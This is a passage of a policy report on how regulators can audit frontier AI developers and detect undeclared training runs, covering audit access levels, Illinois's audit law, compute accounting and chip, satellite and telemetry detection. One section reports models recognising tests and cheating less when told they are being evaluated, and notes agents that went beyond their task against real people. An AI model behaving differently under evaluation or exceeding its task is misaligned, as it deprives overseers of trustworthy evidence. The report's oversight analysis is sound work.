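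Automated checks look more promising for routine work. Software could confirm that a safety framework covers every topic the law lists, that an incident report arrived within 72 hours, or that a company's declared training matches its data centre logs. Cheaper checks should also reduce violations, as they do in the inspection game. But automated checks work only on the records a company supplies, and the best software for reading those records may be a model made by the company being checked.

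### Capture and the job market

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it supervises, and lobbying is one way this happens. According to Zenner and Koomen, the digital industry spent a record €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. That was more than three times the AI Office's budget that year, although the lobbying covered every digital law, not only the AI Act. The five largest American platforms together had more than one meeting a day with the Commission.

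Developers can also influence regulators more subtly, through jobs. Ireland has appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. *Trust but Verify* shows how small the AI field is. Of the people who wrote or advised on it, one has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and an agency short of expertise benefits from hiring people who have seen how developers work. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to accuse it of hiding something, especially when the evidence is incomplete.

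The same concern applies to contractors. Zenner and Koomen propose a standing register of outside experts' commercial ties to the companies under supervision, and a waiting period before an expert can advise on a former client. A similar waiting period for departing officials would protect their independence, but it would also make these jobs, which pay a fraction of the market rate, even harder to fill.

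## What must an auditor be allowed to see to catch a violation?

Even an authority with skilled and independent staff can judge only the evidence they see. Audit access means what an auditor or inspector is allowed to see, from a model's answers to the rooms where engineers work. Different kinds of access expose different violations, and a company hiding a violation will try to keep the evidence where inspectors cannot look.

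### From the model's answers to the premises

The narrowest form of access is black-box access, in which an auditor can only send a model questions and read the answers. This can expose a false safety report. For example, if a company states that its model won't help anyone make a nerve agent, an auditor can disprove the statement by getting usable instructions from the model. But nobody can try every possible question, so failing to get instructions doesn't prove the statement true. The auditor also learns nothing about a second model that the company hasn't mentioned.

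Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading private models consisted mainly of queries. An auditor who sees only outputs, they said, can't tell whether a model is harmless or a separate filter is blocking its harmful answers. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

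*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least queries, which are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and give evidence about the system itself. Casper and colleagues could accept this, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The paper also claims that query results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is no longer a safe assumption now that models can recognise tests.

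White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and intermediate calculations, and train the model further. A little extra training can bring back abilities that the developer had trained the model to suppress, so an auditor can catch a company that reported a suppressed dangerous ability as absent. But an auditor can't tell from the weights whether the company is secretly using the model internally.

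To catch a violation, an auditor needs records such as training logs, usage data, internal test results and messages, though these won't show anything that went unrecorded. Comparing the test results with the company's official report would reveal any finding the company had left out, and the messages might show who decided to omit it.

An auditor can also expose an undeclared training run by adding up records of chip use, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and the logs for a 90-day quarter account for only 88% of their time. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 12% would be enough for a training run of about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. The chips may have been idle, but the auditor would know to ask about the missing time.

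Auditing a developer's logs works only if the developer keeps them honestly. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

Interviews can reveal what the records omit. Engineers questioned separately may describe a project the company never declared, or say that the company ignores its own release checklist when a deadline is near. Interviews are a poor source for technical facts such as the size of a training run, and they can't uncover a project that the company has confined to a few people the auditor never meets.

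Inspectors who enter a declared site can count the chips and compare them with the company's inventory, which might expose undeclared equipment. But they can't see what the chips are computing, or find an undeclared site.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer may control its best-known product well while neglecting a riskier internal model. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are open about what the lower levels would miss.

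| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months of queries to versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Undeclared systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across several departments | Undeclared training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
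| AAL-3 | Years of full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that the designers never thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

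Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say neither would reliably find hidden development. An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence, but assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. These audits are good at finding carelessness, such as a safety test that the company says it ran but didn't.

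Sampling can also miss a hidden project. Suppose the project left traces in 40 of 10,000 log entries. A random sample of 200 entries would include at least one of them just over half the time, and a sample of 600 would do so 92% of the time. If the company kept the project out of the logs, no sample would find it. AAL-3 is the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect major undeclared runs, and only if compute accounting is good enough.

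AAL-4 assumes that the company has ample resources and will use every opportunity to cheat. The chips themselves would produce evidence of what they had run, so auditors would not have to rely on one set of logs, and auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams would reach their conclusions separately, specialists would attack the verification system to find weak points, and employees could earn a bounty for revealing computing power that the company had not accounted for. Such an audit should detect even fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

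They judged AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and AAL-3 at least very difficult. Their estimates of when each will be feasible assume that large investments begin soon. A law requiring AAL-4 today would therefore demand a level of assurance that nobody can provide.

One company has already gone beyond AAL-1. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, into its offices and gave them company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they had the same access to internal systems as an employee.

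METR's evaluators used their access to Anthropic to check part of a risk report the company had published in August. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report and a chat window would have had little basis for that second judgement. But no law required Anthropic to let METR in, and a company with a secret model would be less likely to invite anyone.

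### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire and pay an independent firm of its choice to audit it every year. The firm must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Apart from the fee, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

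The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires the developer to hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. It also lets the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The audit provisions do not mention model weights, staff interviews or visits to data centres, so an auditor who wants any of these will have to persuade the developer that they are reasonably necessary.

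According to WSGR Data Advisor, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and how the firm handles conflicts of interest. Under the amendment, the lead auditor signs it.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

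The Act doesn't tell auditors to look for undeclared models, but it gives them a reason to ask about such models. The section they audit requires developers to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking those summaries requires a full list of the models staff are using. A company with a secret model would then have to refuse to provide the list or give its auditor a false one.

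A developer could also skip the audit. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer with something serious to hide would easily choose to pay it, although the public could see that the report was missing.

### When the audited company pays

The ban on fees that depend on results removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. The audit provisions do not stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable firm the following year. Suppose an annual audit costs $1 million and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years. A damning first report doesn't put that year's fee at risk, but it may cost the auditor the other $9 million.

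Gujarat made its pollution auditors more honest by paying them from a central pool, assigning them at random and checking their readings unannounced. Illinois has adopted none of these measures.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may approve whatever it does, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence about how well they work. At AAL-3, however, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

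According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees and let the agency assign the auditors. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that counts as a large developer 0.2% of its revenue.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may soften its findings if the company admits it voluntarily, because it needs to be invited back. METR still published its doubts about Anthropic's July models, which is encouraging, but that is one case involving an unusually open company.

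### When the model recognises the test

Tests of behaviour rely on a model acting the same way for an auditor as for everyone else, but recent models often work out that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

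Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's testing, includes a measurement from November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card includes little information about how the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount the model's good results. The 43% also comes from artificial scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary work.

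A small experiment with a sister model illustrates how telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began by saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, with rates of 57% and 53%.

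The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the rates are right, an auditor who ran the test ten times would have a 98% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once if it didn't know it was being tested, but only a 52% chance if it did.

Auditors can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this may be becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

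The institute had warned of this in May. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight, including audits before release, were likely to erode unless developers acted to preserve them.

Models' ability to recognise tests strengthens the case for giving auditors access to a model's internals, where Anthropic's investigators found signs of such recognition. It also makes records of ordinary use more valuable, because a model doing a customer's work has less reason to suspect that it is being audited. Test recognition does only limited harm to the search for hidden development. It can make a false safety report harder to disprove, but it doesn't change whether the company declared a training run or how many chips are in the building.

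### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about deep access. A model's weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the safeguards in the company's own products. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Auditors can work in a secure room at the company's site, using its machines and taking nothing away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. This arrangement protects secrets well, but it is slow, and the company may be able to watch what the auditors do. The EU addresses that last risk in its own evaluations by letting the Commission have logging switched off.

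An auditor could also use an interface that runs their analysis on the weights and returns only the results. They might develop the analysis on a mock model before submitting it to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues warn that some results could reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes about which requests are safe.

Where even the results are too sensitive, software could read the confidential records and report only a compliance finding, such as whether any training run above 10^26 operations is missing from the company's declaration. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI for this review. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure areas of specialised chips to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Auditors often find violations by following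 up something odd, which they can't do if the software reports only "yes" or "no".

Evaluators have security problems of their own. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key giving access to public models in March, and that others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Tests can also cause harm directly. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents went beyond their task by taking sustained action against real people. It has since tightened internet access controls and resumed most testing.

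But keeping auditors out wouldn't make the secrets safe. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research stolen. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because competitors regularly recruit them. A few auditors on company laptops add little to the risk a developer already accepts from its staff. Sending copies of the weights to several outside firms would add much more, and the methods above make that unnecessary.

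Confidentiality also limits what auditors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to say where its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust its judgement.

Keeping such evidence from competitors is a good reason to redact the public version of a report, but a much weaker reason to redact the regulator's copy, because the law can bind the regulator's staff to secrecy. Illinois sends officials only the redacted version, which makes it hard for them to check either the developer or the auditor.

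### Scheduled and surprise visits

An announced audit gives the developer time to collect documents and set up access, and the auditor time to bring in the right specialists. Intensive tests of a model may take weeks, so most of the work at AAL-1 and AAL-2 has to be scheduled.

A dishonest company can use the notice period before an inspection to hide things. Suppose it needs a week to move an undeclared project to other machines and tidy the records. Inspectors who give ten days' notice will probably find nothing, however skilled they are, but with one day's notice they might. In Iraq, inspectors saw a convoy of equipment leaving by the back gate because they had arrived unannounced.

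Brundage and colleagues reserve short-notice and unannounced inspections for AAL-4. But these inspections don't need the unproven technology that makes the rest of that level infeasible, so an authority with the right to enter could start them now.

Surprise visits are poorly suited to testing a model, since the inspectors may have only a day and the engineers they need may be away. They are better for securing evidence, which the inspectors can analyse over the following weeks. If a company's records were tamper-evident, surprise would matter less, because nobody could rewrite them without detection between the announcement and the visit.

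Inspectors who already work in the building, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, don't need to announce themselves. They would notice a new team or a locked room sooner than a visitor would, but after a year of working alongside the engineers, they may be slower to suspect them. Rotating the inspectors would reduce that risk, but new inspectors would know less about the company.

A company may also refuse to show auditors something. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if the company has no adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do, with a fair process for settling disputes. If a company kept inspectors waiting while staff cleared a server room, the delay would then count against it even if the inspectors found the room empty.

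## Can a secret training run be detected from outside the company?

An auditor with full access to a company's declared data centres can still miss an undeclared one. To find it, an authority needs evidence that the company does not control. Training a frontier model produces a lot of this evidence because it uses so much equipment and electricity.

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of compute accounting. The developer would need about 32,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The run would therefore draw about 32 MW continuously, roughly as much as 26,000 American homes.

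Nearly all the electricity used in a training run turns into heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment. Other companies have to sell the chips, build the site and connect it to the grid. The chips also exchange huge amounts of data as they train, but most of that traffic stays inside the building, where a cloud provider can measure it and an outsider can't.

The table below compares the main detection methods. Its ratings for satellite images follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and most of the others follow Ansari, who assessed twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware.

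| Method | What it can reveal | Who must cooperate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration and tracking | Who bought new chips and where they went | Chip makers, buyers, governments | Proposed; feasible while few firms make the chips |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Chip makers | Needs research and development |
| Cloud providers' records | Large jobs on rented chips | Cloud providers | Ready now |
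| Customer checks | Who is renting the chips, and for what stated purpose | Cloud providers, sharing information | Near-term |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Nobody | Ready now for large sites |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Utilities | Ready now for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Cloud provider or data centre owner | Ready now if the user is honest; near-term otherwise |
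| Site visits | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Owner, unless the law compels entry | Needs no new technology |

### Following the chips

Chip production is easy to monitor because few firms are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes owner. Anyone who bought 32,000 chips would then have to account for where they were.

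Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The run in the example would need about 3% of that million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

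Detecting a secret run would also require watching more than the best-known developers. Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A registry limited to those companies would miss most of the capacity that a new entrant could buy or rent.

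A meter inside a chip could show how much work the chip had done, wherever it was. The H100 already has counters for operations and power use, but they were designed to help find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers started now, the meters would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

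### Cloud records and split runs

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. For billing and maintenance, providers already log how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them. If providers also had to check their customers, they would know who each customer is and what it says it is doing. An American executive order of October 2023 sought to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, and it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

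Any reporting threshold gives a developer a reason to split one large run into several jobs that each stay below the threshold, much as money launderers split up large payments. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way for cloud providers to detect this.

The cloud provider first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold to catch the parts of a larger run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26.

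The provider, or a central body, then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that followed one another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, inspectors examine the jobs more closely. Suppose a customer runs six jobs of 2 × 10^25 operations, three with each of two providers. Each provider has a record of only 6 × 10^25 operations, but the six jobs total 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

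The method relies on a developer being able to add other activity to a job but not remove the operations that training requires. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Seferis and Fist did not test the method on any data, so its accuracy is unknown. The method also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers share reports about large customers, which they only partly do today. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that new ways of training could defeat it.

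The method would also produce many false alarms. Besides checking the total, inspectors would look at any customer whose suspicious jobs together run fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 2,600 chips at the rate used above. With a legal threshold of 10^25, it would take only 260, which many ordinary businesses and universities might rent. Seferis and Fist accept needless inspections so that inspectors miss fewer runs.

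Cloud records are least useful for detecting secret training runs by companies that own their data centres. Google trains frontier models and also runs one of the largest clouds, so under this scheme it would report on itself.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, so they are the natural way to search for an undeclared one, especially abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

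Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones mostly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or chillers normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

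Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre uses nearly as much power at night as by day, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so an authority could check each one. Above 0.1 MW there are between 10,000 and 30,000, among millions of other customers with similar loads. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training.

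Both methods could easily detect the run in the example, which draws 32 MW. A run of 10^25 operations over the same 90 days would need about 3,200 chips and 3.2 MW, as much power as the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

These figures apply to buildings that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if actively concealed, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that the 10 MW limit rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

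A government looking for a site on its own territory can also search building permits, customs records and applications for grid connections, and an employee might tell it the address. If satellites, electricity records and chip sales each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a site, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed, slightly less than the 69% needed to deter the invented company. In practice the methods are not independent, because a site too small to be noticed in a satellite image is also less likely to stand out in a utility's accounts.

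### Telling training from other work

Once an authority knows about a data centre, it still has to find out whether the chips are training a model or doing something else, such as answering customers' questions. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) tried to do this with telemetry, the readings that chips give about their own operation. They took nine readings once a second, including temperature, power draw, memory use and data traffic. None of these reveals the model or its training data, so a company could share them without giving away trade secrets.

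The test set contained 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to recent data centre hardware. In 867 of the runs the chips were training a model, and in 421 of those the researchers had disguised the training. In another 352 the chips were running finished models, and in the remaining 185 they were doing other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing, or were idle.

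The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads as training. A version built with data from eight types of chip was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. The classifier works because training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and the extra work affects the chip's power draw. But its accuracy falls to between 43% and 87% when an evader knows how it works and uses a disguise that was not in the classifier's training data.

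A larger training run might be easier for the authority to detect. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, partly because the chips exchange data in recognisable patterns. But the largest machine they tested had eight chips, whereas the run in the example would use 32,000.

The results are also reliable only if nobody alters the readings. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider can collect them itself. In a developer's own data centre, the developer controls the software that reports them, so the authority would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, which manufacturers have not yet built. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of activity in a chip's timing and memory that would remain useful even if neither the chip nor its operator could be trusted.

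An inspector could also bring a separate instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no earlier data on. The step in which training updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise.

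Such a probe doesn't rely on the operator's honesty, but somebody has to enter the building to install it, and inspectors would probably have to stay to make sure it remained in place. The experiment also covered only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that some disguises were much harder to detect than others, but every disguise slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

A slower run is easier to catch by other means, such as random visits. With three random visits a year, there is a 42% chance that at least one falls within a two-month run, as calculated earlier. If a disguise lengthened the run by the amounts in this experiment, and the developer added no chips to compensate, that chance would rise to between 54% and 90%.

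*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such sensors with other evidence. Inspectors would repeat part of a declared training run on computers they trusted, to check that it produced the claimed result. They would then compare the total computing work the company declared with an estimate based on the electricity its chips used. An unexplained difference would suggest an undeclared run. This method would not require inspectors to trust the company's logs, as log-based compute accounting does.

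Baker and colleagues think that several such layers could eventually verify whether even a state determined to cheat is complying, but that it will probably be possible to get around the layers based on chips and sensors until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

### When most alarms are false

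An accuracy of 98% may not be high enough to act on if violations are rare. Suppose an authority monitors 100,000 clusters (groups of connected chips), and one in 1,000 hides a training run. Its detector is right 98% of the time, both for clusters that hide training and for those that don't.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster hides training | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Cluster does not | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
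| Total | 2,096 | 97,904 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,096 alarms, only 98, or about 5%, are true. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the share would be about 3%. The detector is still useful because it narrows the search from 100,000 clusters to about 2,100 and misses only two violations. But it would be unfair to fine a company, or even name it publicly, because of one alarm.

A second detector with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. It would narrow the 2,096 suspicious clusters to 136, of which 96 (71%) would really be hiding training. But two classifiers that use the same readings would probably make the same mistakes, so a power probe or a check of the cluster's job records would be a better second test.

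Longer monitoring helps an authority rule out brief false alarms, but not persistent ones. Rahman and Tajdari measured their classifier's error rate on 30-second stretches, and there are 259,200 of those in 90 days. At that rate, the classifier would flag a chip that did no training nearly 8,000 times over the 90 days. An authority could ignore brief, scattered alarms and investigate those that last for days. But if a lawful scientific program resembles training, the classifier may flag it for as long as it runs.

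The share of true alarms also depends on where the authority looks. If inspectors had reason to believe that one in 20 clusters in a group hid training, they could expect 72% of the first detector's alarms to be true. Intelligence about chip purchases or power use, even if too weak to prove anything alone, therefore makes a classifier much more useful.

Even when a classifier correctly detects a training run, that does not establish a violation. Most frontier developers train models lawfully every day, and the detection doesn't show whether the run is declared, how large the finished model will be or what it will be able to do. The classifier is most useful where a company has told the authority that a building is only for serving customers.

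### A shrinking threshold

All of this assumes that a dangerous model takes enormous computing power to train. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

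backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Even so, the company had expected its models to grow faster. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

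The three American state laws use the 10^26 threshold, so a developer's duty to report on each new frontier model does not cover models below it. A company could keep such a model secret without withholding anything the state is legally entitled to know. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models and that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

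Sacks objected that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. That depends on the law's other provisions. The revenue threshold in the state laws already spares smaller developers most of the duties, and a federal law could include one too. McCandlish expected the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Some experts instead want the EU to raise its threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to move it from 10^25 to 10^26 because so many models now exceed the lower figure.

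A lower threshold covers more models, but it also means that the authority has to find smaller runs. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would require the following resources for a 90-day run:

| Years from now | Operations | Chips | Power |
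|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 11 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |

In just over a year, the run's power draw would fall below 10 MW, the level at which satellite detection is reliable. Better chips would shorten that time further.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined which measures would still work after such a decline. They expect chip tracking to hold up best, because a registry follows each chip separately and works the same way whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 1,000. Monitoring declared data centres also remains possible, though it costs more as the number of sites grows. The search for hidden sites fails first, yet the eight proposals for international agreements that they reviewed focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

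Four of those proposals would forbid training above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 90-day run at the highest limit would take about 320,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. At the lowest limit, the same length of run would take about 320 chips, too few to expect detection by satellite or by a utility. Enforcing a limit that low would therefore depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips were.

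How much this matters depends on which models the authority is worried about. If it wants to oversee the most capable models at any given time, it can still expect large runs, since developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better models, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If it fears a fixed capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the training run needed to produce it keeps shrinking while the danger stays the same. The authority then has limited time to register chips before those runs become too small to detect.

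Rules could instead depend on what a model can do. McCandlish wants regulators to consider capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of a training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set limits based partly on a model's loss, which measures how well it compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees advantages in this but points out that loss does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

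These measures may describe risk better than compute does, but an authority can apply them only if it has the model or trusts the developer's own figures. Compute leaves traces that an authority can look for from outside the company, even when it doesn't yet know that a model exists.

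## Do the rules reach models used only inside the company?

Even if an authority detects a training run, the law may not require the company to report the resulting model. Many duties begin when a company releases a model, and a company can profit from a powerful model without releasing it.

The most valuable internal use is probably AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) collects statements from company heads about how far this had gone by 2025. Dario Amodei said that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If a secret model let a company do twelve months of research in eight, the company could do three years' work in two and sell the resulting products without mentioning how it made them.

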